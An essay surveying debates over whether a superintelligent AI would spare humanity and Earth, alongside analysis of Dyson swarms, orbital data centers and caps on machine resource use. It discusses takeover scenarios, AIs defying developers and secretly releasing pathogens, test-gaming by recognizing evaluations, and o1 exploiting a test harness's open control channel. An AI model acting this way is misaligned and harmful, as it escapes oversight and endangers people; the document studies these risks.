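Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but a stranger who asked him for $77 wouldn't get it. An AI would lose little by sparing Earth because the solar system is so large, but that size gives it no reason to do so. An AI that placed no value on Earth would have slightly more resources without the gap.

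Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen himself. If he gave $77 to requests at random, he would go broke after about two billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend money on. The objectors therefore agree with Yudkowsky's point that the outcome depends on what the AI cares about.

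He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes perhaps a hundred times as much, because crops store only about 1% of the light that falls on them, but that is still a tiny fraction of Earth's sunlight.

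### Why gains from trade don't protect land

People might hope to pay for their sunlight by trading with the AIs. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
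| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. But the law compares trade only with no trade, not with Freedonia taking over Sylvania's kitchens and staffing them with its own workers. Those workers would make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours instead of 45. If Freedonia had workers to spare and could invade using few resources, it might gain much more from the takeover than the one hour it saves through trade.

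The law also assumes that the weaker party survives. A horse can still do useful work after its owner buys a truck, but the owner will keep it only if the work is worth more than the hay. Yudkowsky also mentions that Europeans in the Americas often gained more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

People need Earth's land and sunlight to live. A superintelligence would gain by leaving these to people only if people could use them to make something it valued more than anything it could make with them itself. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a strange coincidence. A superintelligence might want something that people sell, but it would compare the price with the cost of making its own.

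### Whether an AI would want all the sunlight

The argument depends on at least one powerful AI always having a use for more energy. If a few gigawatts were enough for every AI, they could all do without the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect such an AI is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

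Yudkowsky also points to a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. While looking for the fault, o1 found that the testers had left open a control channel for the machine that ran the test. It used the channel to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. He thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains this kind of persistence.

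The test is weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources. The model went around an obstacle to finish a job that people had given it, and the job ended once it had the text. One reader offered HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its developers trained it only to win, so once victory is certain, it often takes more moves than it needs to finish the game. But HexHex has nothing to gain outside the board, so it is equally weak evidence of what an AI would do with spare resources.

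Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with modest goals may not stay modest. An AI that avoids effort could build a harder-working one to serve it, since that might take less effort than doing the work itself. And if an AI has many goals, only one has to be open-ended for the AI to want all of the Sun's energy.

### Soares on harvesting both

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argues that an AI can use both Earth and space, as long as it gets more resources from Earth than it uses to extract them. He is responding to the suggestion that AIs would mine asteroids and leave people alone.

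One of his examples is burning living things for fuel. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning all the living matter on a square meter of Earth would release about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers there in a day. That is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tons of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. But the Sun gives off that much energy every 50 microseconds, so the fuel would matter only to an AI that still depended on Earth and wanted a faster start.

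Soares's other reason, which doesn't depend on resources, is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch people forever while they tried to evade its surveillance.

The researcher Carl Shulman disputed this in the discussion of Soares's post. He calculated that running several superintelligent guards for every person on Earth would take little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. An AI with a whole solar system could easily spare the energy for that, but one that had only just escaped human control could not. The danger from a rival, like the value of fuel, is therefore greatest at the beginning, before the AI has moved much of its industry into space.

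### Infrared from a Dyson swarm

Soares also says that Earth would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors. It might not, because the collectors can't keep the energy they absorb. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that they must give off all the energy they consume as waste heat, unless they send some of it away in another form, such as radio waves. Astronomers look for this waste heat when they search for alien civilizations. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a swarm of collectors would dim its star's visible light but glow in the infrared.

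If the swarm lay between the Sun and Earth, had no gaps and radiated equally in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as it does now, but nearly all of it as infrared. The planet would be dark, and plants would die because they can't live on infrared, but the oceans might not freeze. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) predicts that a Dyson sphere would reduce the energy that reaches Earth's surface and make life there much less likely to survive. The total energy reaching Earth would fall only if the swarm sent its heat elsewhere, but most life would lose its source of food either way.

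Leaving a gap in the swarm would instead overheat Earth, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. Earth would get its usual sunlight through the gap, plus about the same amount of energy in infrared from the rest of the swarm. If Earth reflected 30% of the infrared, as it does of sunlight, it would absorb twice as much heat as now. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth's temperature in kelvins would rise by 19%, taking the average surface temperature from 15°C to about 69°C. The real figure would probably be higher, because Earth reflects less infrared than sunlight and because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat.

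Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, modeled a swarm of solar panels and concluded that life on Earth could survive only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even there, a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters proposed a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance and turn 4% of the Sun's energy into electricity.

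| Swarm | Effect on Earth |
|---|---|
| Inside Earth's orbit, complete, no gap | Dark, with about as much incoming energy as now |
| Inside Earth's orbit, complete except for a gap | At least 54°C warmer |
| Inside Earth's orbit, captures 4% of sunlight, with a gap | About 3°C warmer |
| Beyond Earth's orbit, complete (Peters) | 140°C warmer |
| Beyond Earth's orbit, 22% coverage (Peters) | Less than 3°C warmer |

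The three results for swarms inside Earth's orbit come from the same simple heat balance, not from a climate model.

Machines might not choose the arrangement that is safest for Earth. According to pv magazine, Peters puts the panels far from the Sun because solar cells work badly when hot, and a complete sphere at Earth's distance would reach about 400 kelvins (127°C). But *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that a larger sphere gains very little for the extra material it needs, which favors small, hot swarms close to the Sun.

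Material is also a problem, because even Peters's partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 54 times the mass of the asteroid belt. His figures imply cells about 0.2 millimeters thick, and thinner cells would need less silicon. But a machine economy building a swarm of this kind would have to take apart planets as well as asteroids.

Yudkowsky's $77 is also the lowest possible price, because it treats the Sun as a point when the Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. For light from the whole Sun to reach Earth, a swarm at 0.3 times Earth's distance would need a gap nearly a million kilometers across. That is about 3 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $5 million. The AI could bring the price back down toward $77 by catching most of the escaping light with more collectors farther out. Collectors this close to the Sun would also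 orbit it about every 60 days, and each one that crossed the gap would have to turn edge-on or move aside.

Keeping the infrared away from Earth could take more resources than leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth would look tiny from any one radiator, so directing heat away from it might waste very little energy. But the AI would have to fit this protection to every radiator that faced Earth and maintain it for as long as people lived there. It could instead build a heat shield near Earth, which would also need upkeep.

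### Slight care and a tiny price

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that even if sparing people took more of an AI's resources, the amount would still be trivial. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so it would let people live if it cared about them even slightly. He says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that to protect nature, help strangers or honor gods they don't believe in. Shulman said he agreed almost completely.

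Christiano estimates that most of what an AI would lose by sparing Earth comes from delay. He guesses that taking care not to ruin Earth would slow the AI's expansion by about a month. The loss would be permanent, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. A civilization that set out today could reach galaxies at most about 16.5 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year, or one part in 66 billion a month, which is within Christiano's range.

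One critic replied that people can live cheaply on Earth only while the planet is intact. If machines were dismantling it, an AI would have to provide air, food and a safe place to live, which would be expensive. An AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival might not pay for an artificial habitat.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, even counting protection. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. But if an AI cares only slightly about people and the options that use the fewest resources satisfy it, people could survive and still lose Earth. Greenblatt acknowledges that such an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in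 a shelter.

Another critic questioned whether slight care would lead an AI to set aside even a small share of its resources. A billionth of everything within reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly prefers a galaxy to Earth would set aside nothing for Earth. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI gives up a small fraction of what it has, however rich it becomes. He thinks people often care this way, and that few would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even among those who try to do the most good overall.

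Soares doubts that such care would protect people as they are now. He compares the AI to people who set out to preserve the environment but also decide to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change nature so much that little of it remained. An AI that valued something like humanity might likewise replace people with a version it liked better. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways they wouldn't want, but he thinks a complete lack of care is less likely than Soares does.

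The two sides also disagree about how easily an AI would come to care about people. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences, as people do, and thinks these could easily include some concern for the civilization that built them. He also thinks an AI might spare people in the hope of a reward from other powerful beings, such as aliens it might one day meet who wanted humanity alive, or someone it suspected of testing it in a simulation.

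Greenblatt thinks that if AIs that defied their developers seized nearly all power, there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. That motive might still not save people if the AIs were impatient, made mistakes or were racing one another. A race is quite possible. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* points out that a swarm could grow without any central plan as many separate groups sought more energy. Every group would then have to leave the gap for Earth open.

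Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after such a takeover at about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for 15 percentage points, and most of the rest comes from violence during the takeover and from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. He expects about half of all people to die, averaged across possible outcomes. In later comments he was somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial growth alone would kill most people at 35%. One reader of his notes put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. All these numbers are personal guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort.

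Greenblatt's notes became part of the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that they agree on the main point, since even in Greenblatt's better outcomes people would live at best like zoo animals. Soares accepts that an AI might keep copies of people to sell to aliens, but says most people would regard the process as death.

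### Whether conflict would cost more than it gains

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, thinks people could survive even if AIs didn't care about them. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, he points out that workers often sell billionaires far more than $77 worth of labor, and that weak countries are usually at peace with strong ones. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it would gain less than the invasion would cost.

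Barnett applies the same reasoning to AIs. People would fight back against an AI that tried to kill them for gain, laws might punish it, and other AIs might stop trusting it. It would gain only the material in people's bodies, which it could find almost anywhere. The bodies of everyone alive weigh about 400 million tons together, a six-billionth of the mass of the asteroid belt. If that were all an AI stood to gain, even a war that did it very little harm would not be worth fighting.

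But the AI would also gain Earth itself, and would no longer need to leave a gap in the swarm, steer heat away or watch for rivals. So Barnett's argument is more convincing as a reason not to use people for raw material than as a reason to leave them the planet.

Barnett's critics mostly argue that a superintelligence could win a war with almost no effort or loss. In their scenario, an AI with very advanced biotechnology or molecular machinery secretly releases a virus, or machines the size of cells, that spreads worldwide before anyone falls ill, so people never get a chance to fight back. Barnett answers that the AI's losses don't have to be large to deter it, only larger than its gains, and he doubts they would be zero. Some readers also doubt such technology is physically possible, while others point out that an AI could use the extra energy to send more probes to distant galaxies before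 those galaxies passed out of reach.

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that people would fight back if industrial growth were slowly killing them, unless they had lost all power almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, and considers a middle outcome less likely than Greenblatt does. Barnett argues that the prospect of resistance discourages an attack, but it might also lead an AI to strike first and leave no survivors.

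Barnett expects even a completely selfish AI to obey the law if it would lose trading partners and allies by breaking it. He compares it to a man who cares about nobody else but behaves well because he fears prison and a bad reputation. Such fears would restrain AIs as long as people, or AIs willing to protect them, could punish offenders. One critic asked who would enforce a contract against an AI with godlike power. If the most powerful AIs dealt only with one another, they could keep their promises to each other and still take Earth from people.

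### What each side assumes about motives

None of these arguments depends on AIs hating people.

| | What the argument requires |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | At least one powerful AI always wants more resources, gives people no weight, and faces nobody able to stop it |
| Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt | The AIs in control care a little about people as they actually are, or expect someone else to reward them for sparing people |
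| Barnett | AIs expect to lose more through violence than they would gain |

Today's chatbots often sound as if they care about people, and one reader asked Soares why that didn't count against his view. The answer was that a system trained on human writing can describe human values without sharing them, so its behavior would be better evidence than its words. Researchers could put an AI agent in charge of a simulated economy where it could protect bystanders by spending very little. If the agent kept spending a fixed fraction of its wealth on protecting them as it grew richer, that would support Greenblatt's idea of care. If it stopped once the same fraction could buy something much larger, that would support his critics.

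Researchers could also check whether the agent left the bystanders as they were or changed them to suit itself, which is what Soares worries about. They would need to repeat the tests after training the agent to be more capable, because he expects that an AI's slight preference for people will become distorted as the AI improves. They could also measure the agent's impatience, because an AI that strongly preferred to expand now would give up much more to avoid a month's delay.

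Even good results would leave doubt, because an AI might recognize the test and behave well only to pass it. Yudkowsky also argues that a person may seem to have no wish to rule the world only because they have never had the chance. Similarly, an AI in a small simulation hasn't had the chance to take a planet.

Barnett's assumption is easier to check, because much of it concerns power. If several companies and countries have AIs of similar ability, an AI that uses violence risks retaliation and damage to its reputation. If one AI pulls far ahead, or if new biotechnology makes attack much easier than defense, violence becomes less risky. People could observe both trends before any machine economy reached the asteroids.

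## Whether expansion ends the competition or postpones it

When the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, its chairman, Brendan Carr, spoke of "moving compute capacity beyond Earth", the Los Angeles Times reports. People on the ground gain only if satellites take the place of data centers on Earth. For the next few years, that depends mostly on whether companies are held back more by a shortage of chips or of power. Over longer periods, it depends on how fast machines' energy use grows and on whether anyone limits what they may use on Earth.

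### When a chip in orbit replaces one on the ground

Suppose the world's factories make enough AI chips in a year to draw 20 GW, and companies on the ground can find power for 30 GW. Every chip then gets used. If a company launches 5 GW of those chips into space, ground sites get 15 GW instead of 20.

Suppose factories make 40 GW of chips, but ground sites can power only 30 GW. The other 10 GW would sit idle. Launching 5 GW of the idle chips into space puts them to work, but companies still use all 30 GW of power on the ground.

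| Chips made in a year | Power available on the ground | Added on the ground without orbit | Added on the ground if 5 GW goes to orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 30 GW | 20 GW | 15 GW |
| 32 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW | 27 GW |
| 40 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |

The example holds chip production fixed, but over several years, orders from orbital operators would encourage chipmakers to expand their factories, and some of the relief would disappear.

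The figure of 20 GW is close to the world's current yearly output of advanced chips, by Musk's account. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a factory meant to produce one terawatt of processors a year, which he said was 50 times what all makers of advanced chips now produce, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. That puts current output at about 20 GW a year, so SpaceX's goal of launching 100 GW a year would take five times as many advanced chips as the world now makes.

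### Chips or power

Companies are short of both chips and power, and people close to the industry disagree about which shortage matters more. *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026), from the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, argues that the bottleneck is computing and power infrastructure, not processors as the industry had thought. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in September that electricity was becoming the main constraint, but that SpaceX could already see where the power, buildings and permits for its 2027 expansion would come from. He called the allocation of Nvidia chips "the piece that we don't control", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Chases 3-Week Winning Streak*.

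SpaceX has quickly expanded the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies its data centers near Memphis. Between February and July 2026, the plant grew from 27 gas turbines to 69, and from about 495 megawatts to more than 1,200, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). A company with enough money can evidently get around both the queue for grid connections and the backlog of turbine orders, at least for one large site.

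Chips have been harder to find. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX had tried to rent computing from other companies and found none available on any of five kinds of chip. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reports him saying that even H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, now rent for more than when they were new. An operator with plenty of new chips but too little power would replace its H100s with chips that do several times as much work with the same electricity. H100s would then lose value, so their rising rents suggest that new chips are scarce. However, Musk rents out computing himself and benefits if customers believe there is a shortage.

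SpaceX warns in its prospectus that a chip shortage could hold back its orbital plans too, according to JBizNews' *SpaceX IPO Filing Warns AI Chip Shortage Could Limit Musk's Plan*. Forethought also expects chip production to limit orbital computing before rockets do.

For now, chips appear to be scarcer than power, because money can fix a power shortage faster than a chip shortage. A satellite launched in 2027 would mostly carry chips that could have gone to a ground site, but SpaceX will launch very few satellites that year. By the time rockets can lift tens of gigawatts, Terafab or its competitors may have ended the chip shortage, and orbital computing would then add to construction on the ground rather than replace it. Each gigawatt in orbit may therefore relieve Earth most in the early years, when very little computing is in orbit.

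### SpaceX builds in both places

SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computing capacity on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. All of that capacity was on the ground. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that SpaceX spent $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in third-quarter capital spending on AI, and that it earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity.

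SpaceX's targets for computing on the ground have risen while its targets for orbit have slipped. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that in August, Musk said the company would have closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027. In October he said it would have 13 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* reports that in June, SpaceX aimed to have 1 gigawatt in orbit by the end of 2027 and to increase that tenfold every year. By November, Johnsen expected the first satellites in 2027 and gigawatt-scale capacity only in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX To Self-Fund Majority Of Compute Expansion, CFO Says*.

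New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that Musk also wants 20 GW of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027. That is 7 GW more than his target for computing. Cooling equipment and spare capacity may account for some of the difference, but he seems to be preparing power for more chips than he expects to have. If so, each chip he launches will leave room for another in a building that already has electricity.

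SpaceX plans to use the same computer design in orbit and on the ground, so it will be able to choose where to send each computer. SpaceWar argues that the company has already shown its preference by negotiating leases for ground computing that run until May 2029. The leases are weak evidence because SpaceX doesn't expect much capacity in orbit before 2029, and most of its hosting agreements commit customers for only about six months.

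The rent lost to delay is a better guide to what SpaceX will do. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that large amounts of computing available soon can rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. In Forethought's middle scenario, computing in orbit saves $2.6 billion per gigawatt over five years compared with using the grid. At the top rent, a 19-day delay would cancel that saving. At a more ordinary rent of $12 billion a year, a delay of about two and a half months would cancel it. Johnsen has suggested that orbital systems could match the cost of ground data centers as soon as 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX CFO Says First Paying Starship Flight Is Weeks Away*. Even if he is right, a company that can switch on a ground site sooner than an orbital one has good reason to build on the ground.

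Companies might also choose orbit because they can expand faster there. On its *Starmind* product page, SpaceX calls satellites the fastest way to expand because electricity is getting harder to find on Earth. A satellite that is ready in two years would supply computing sooner than a data center that must wait five years for a grid connection. But as long as customers want more computing than anyone can supply, a company trying to expand quickly will use both satellites and data centers on Earth.

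### Two doublings

One million SpaceX satellites would draw an average of 175 GW. The world's data centers used an average of 55 GW in 2025, so adding the satellites would bring the total to 230 GW, a little more than four times as much, or about two doublings. The IEA's projections to 2030 imply that data centers' electricity use will double about every five years. At that rate, the whole constellation would absorb about ten years of growth.

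SpaceX's product page describes a smaller satellite that draws 120 kilowatts on average, and a million of those would cover only about eight years of growth. Demand could also rise faster than the IEA expects. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that AI data centers in the United States would go from 4 GW in 2024 to 123 GW in 2035, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, or two doublings in less than five years.

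The FCC has given SpaceX until November 2040 to deploy all one million satellites. If data centers kept doubling their electricity use every five years until then, they would draw about 440 GW on average. Even if the constellation were complete and every satellite replaced computing on the ground, ground sites would draw 265 GW, nearly five times as much as in 2025. The satellites would have avoided 175 GW of new demand on the ground, but people would still face far more competition for power than they do today.

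### Thirty-one doublings

SpaceX's long-term goal is a civilization that uses the Sun's full power. It calls this "Kardashev II-level", after the Soviet astronomer who proposed the threshold, according to CBS News. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth intercepts. Forethought therefore puts the limit on computing in space at about a billion times the limit on Earth.

An economy whose energy use grows at a steady rate would need even the Sun's entire output surprisingly soon. When an economy uses half of a resource, it is one doubling away from using it all. A second supply of the same size allows only one more doubling, and a supply 2.2 billion times as large allows 31, because 2 to the 31st power is about 2.1 billion. If energy use doubled every year, an economy that used all of Earth's sunlight would need all of the Sun's output 31 years later. At 3% growth a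 year, which doubles energy use about every 23 years, this would take about 730 years.

Expanding to other stars would not sustain this growth for long. Even at the speed of light, the volume machines could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that. Near the Sun there is roughly one star in every 250 cubic light-years. If an economy had used up the Sun's output and kept growing at 3% a year, after about 500 years it would need more stars than it could have reached, even if every star were as bright as the Sun, and most are much dimmer.

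The arithmetic assumes that growth continues, but it may not. Electricity use in the United States barely changed between 2007 and 2020 while the economy grew, because equipment became more efficient and people's demand for heating, lighting and appliances rose slowly. Computing could similarly level off if an extra gigawatt stopped earning back its cost. Johnsen says SpaceX's current contracts often pay back their cost in under a year, so the industry is far from that point. A fleet would also level off if its owner launched the same number of satellites every year.

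A machine economy has fewer natural limits on growth than a human one. People sleep, heat only so many rooms and often choose to have small families. Machines that build more machines have none of these limits, so only their owners, their own goals or a shortage of some resource would make their growth level off.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which limits how much they can use on Earth, whatever its source. People now use about 20 terawatts in total, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The heat from human energy use is tiny compared with the warming from greenhouse gases, and the heat from data centers is smaller still.

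Energy use of 1,200 terawatts, 60 times today's level, would add 1% to the energy Earth absorbs, or about 2.4 watts per square meter. Climate scientists commonly estimate that each extra watt per square meter eventually warms the surface by about 0.8°C, so the surface would warm by about 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. At 3% annual growth, total energy use would reach this level in about 140 years.

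In his 2011 essay *Galactic-Scale Energy*, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), modeled Earth-like planets and found that they could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if their inhabitants' energy use kept growing by about 1% a year. Both calculations show what would happen if growth stayed steady, but nobody can forecast energy use that far ahead.

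Solar power on the ground adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But land becomes a limit at about the same scale. By Forethought's figures, the panels for 1,200 terawatts would cover 40% to 80% of Earth's land.

Moving computing off Earth eases this heat limit, which is a stronger long-term argument for space than saving water. A satellite radiates its heat in many directions, and most of it misses the planet. At 600 km, Earth still fills about 30% of the sky, so a very large fleet would need to fly higher or turn its radiators away from Earth. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the energy down, as O'Neill proposed, would not help, because the energy would still turn into heat on Earth when people used it.

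### Which resources machines would use first

Space has more of nearly everything, but Earth's resources are closer. Mining companies dig iron ore in Australia instead of fetching it from asteroids. Advanced machines could reach asteroids much more easily than people can, but they could also mine Earth more easily. An economy expanding quickly would start with the mines, factories and power lines that already exist.

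How much of Earth a machine economy used before it turned to space would depend on how fast it grew. The table starts from the 55 gigawatts that data centers drew in 2025 and shows when such an economy would reach 1,200 terawatts, a little over 14 doublings later. The last column gives the time from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's entire output.

| Time to double | From today's data centers to 1,200 terawatts | From Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output |
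|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 months | 31 months |
| 1 year | 14 years | 31 years |
| 5 years, as the IEA projects for data centers | 72 years | 155 years |
| 23 years (3% growth) | 340 years | 730 years |

Suppose machines needed 20 years to build mines and factories in space that could grow without supplies from Earth. An economy that doubled every five years would have only 16 times as much computing by then, and Earth could still support it. An economy that doubled every year would pass 1,200 terawatts after 14 years, six years before the mines and factories were ready.

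Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an even faster economy, which consists mostly of "ems", software copies of particular human brains, and doubles about every month. Hanson, an economist, expects the ems to crowd into a few dense cities, because minds that run much faster than ours lose a lot of time when messages travel far. Fast growth is also a reason to stay near home. An investment that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so a year-long trip to an asteroid would have to earn more than that to be worthwhile. Hanson's economy is a thought experiment, and output can grow faster than energy use if machines become more efficient. But slower economies also have an incentive to avoid delays, and today a month's delay in using a gigawatt of AI chips can cost $4.2 billion.

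However, distance doesn't force machines to choose between Earth and space. They could send a small factory to an asteroid and keep building on Earth, and the factory would barely reduce what they could build here. They also wouldn't have to use up Earth before expanding elsewhere. People live on the planet's surface and need very little of its material, so machines could in principle take a great deal and still leave enough for everyone.

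Using both Earth and space does not by itself protect people. Suppose industry in space starts at a millionth of the size of industry on Earth and both double at the same rate. When industry on Earth reaches the heat limit, industry in space will still be a millionth of its size. Machines would leave room for people only if space industry grew much faster or if something stopped the growth on Earth. The harm would also begin long before Earth ran out of anything. People have driven many species out of their habitats by farming and building there, without wanting anything from the species themselves.

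A machine economy would lose surprisingly little by stopping growth on Earth. Twenty doublings after a cap took effect, the space industry would be as large as the one on Earth. If it doubled every year, the machines would wait about two decades in exchange for most of 31 further doublings. Patient machines might accept that delay, but machines in an economy where speed matters as much as it does in Hanson's would probably refuse to wait unless forced.

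Musk thinks companies will move AI computing to space without being forced. In November 2025 he predicted that AI in space would be far more cost-effective than AI on the ground long before people exhausted Earth's energy sources. If he is right, companies would stop building new data centers on the ground because satellites would be cheaper. But existing sites would keep running as long as they earned more than their operating costs. A Terafab that each year produced enough chips to use a terawatt of power would also need power and water on Earth, even if every chip went to orbit.

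### What a binding limit would require

Competition for Earth's resources would end for good only if a limit on machines' use of them held while the economy kept growing. The limit would matter only if machines would use more without it. It would also have to be a fixed amount of power, land and water, because a limit of 1% of the economy's energy would rise as the economy used more.

Prices would not provide such a limit, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate from a simulation that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion a year in revenue from a gigawatt of computing used to answer customers' requests. Renting the chips would cost about $12 billion, leaving $88 billion, or about $10 for every kilowatt-hour. American households pay about 18 cents. The estimate reflects a severe shortage and comes from a firm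 that sells data to the industry. But even with a fifth of the revenue, about $8 billion would remain after the rent, or roughly 90 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is five times what households pay.

Local rules can protect a town but not a region. The measures that voters approved in November 2026 mostly limit individual sites, so a developer can move to the next county or build many small sites. State rules can be just as easy to avoid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Musk's company put its gas turbines one kilometer across a state border to avoid a permitting process. The turbines still burn gas and pollute the air near Memphis.

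A government could instead cap the total electricity, land and water that data centers and automated factories may use, then auction permits within the cap. If governments had frozen data centers' electricity use at its 2025 level and demand doubled every five years, data centers would need another 385 GW from elsewhere by 2040, more than twice what SpaceX's million satellites would supply. The cap would make satellites replace ground construction, whichever input was scarce. If companies couldn't launch enough of them, computing would become more expensive and some of the growth wouldn't happen. Regulators would also have to cap the launches' effects on the atmosphere, or companies could replace damage on the ground with damage to the ozone layer.

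Officials could check such a cap fairly easily for now. A gigawatt site needs turbines, panels or transmission lines that are visible from above, and its heat shows up on infrared cameras. Deciding which uses count toward the cap would be harder. A data center may serve a hospital in the morning and an automated mine in the afternoon, and a strict limit on "machine use" could deprive people of services they want.

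Countries would also have reasons to cheat on a cap or stay out of it, since a country without one could attract the others' data centers. Two older agreements provide some evidence of when countries cooperate despite such incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers found affordable substitutes and partly because members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Cheap orbital computing could similarly replace data centers on Earth, and countries with a cap could refuse to sell AI chips to countries without one. The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining in Antarctica. That ban has held, but hardly anyone could yet have profited from breaking it, so it is weak evidence that countries would keep to a cap that cost machine owners a great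 deal.

A chip embargo would work as long as a few factories on Earth make all the advanced chips. It would work against companies, governments and perhaps even disobedient AI systems, because none of them could expand without new chips. It would stop working once machines could make their own chips in space. Any limit on expansion would then depend on the machines choosing to respect it, or on defenders on Earth strong enough to enforce it. People would have the best chance of setting a limit before then, while courts can still fine the machines' owners and utilities can still cut off the machines' power.
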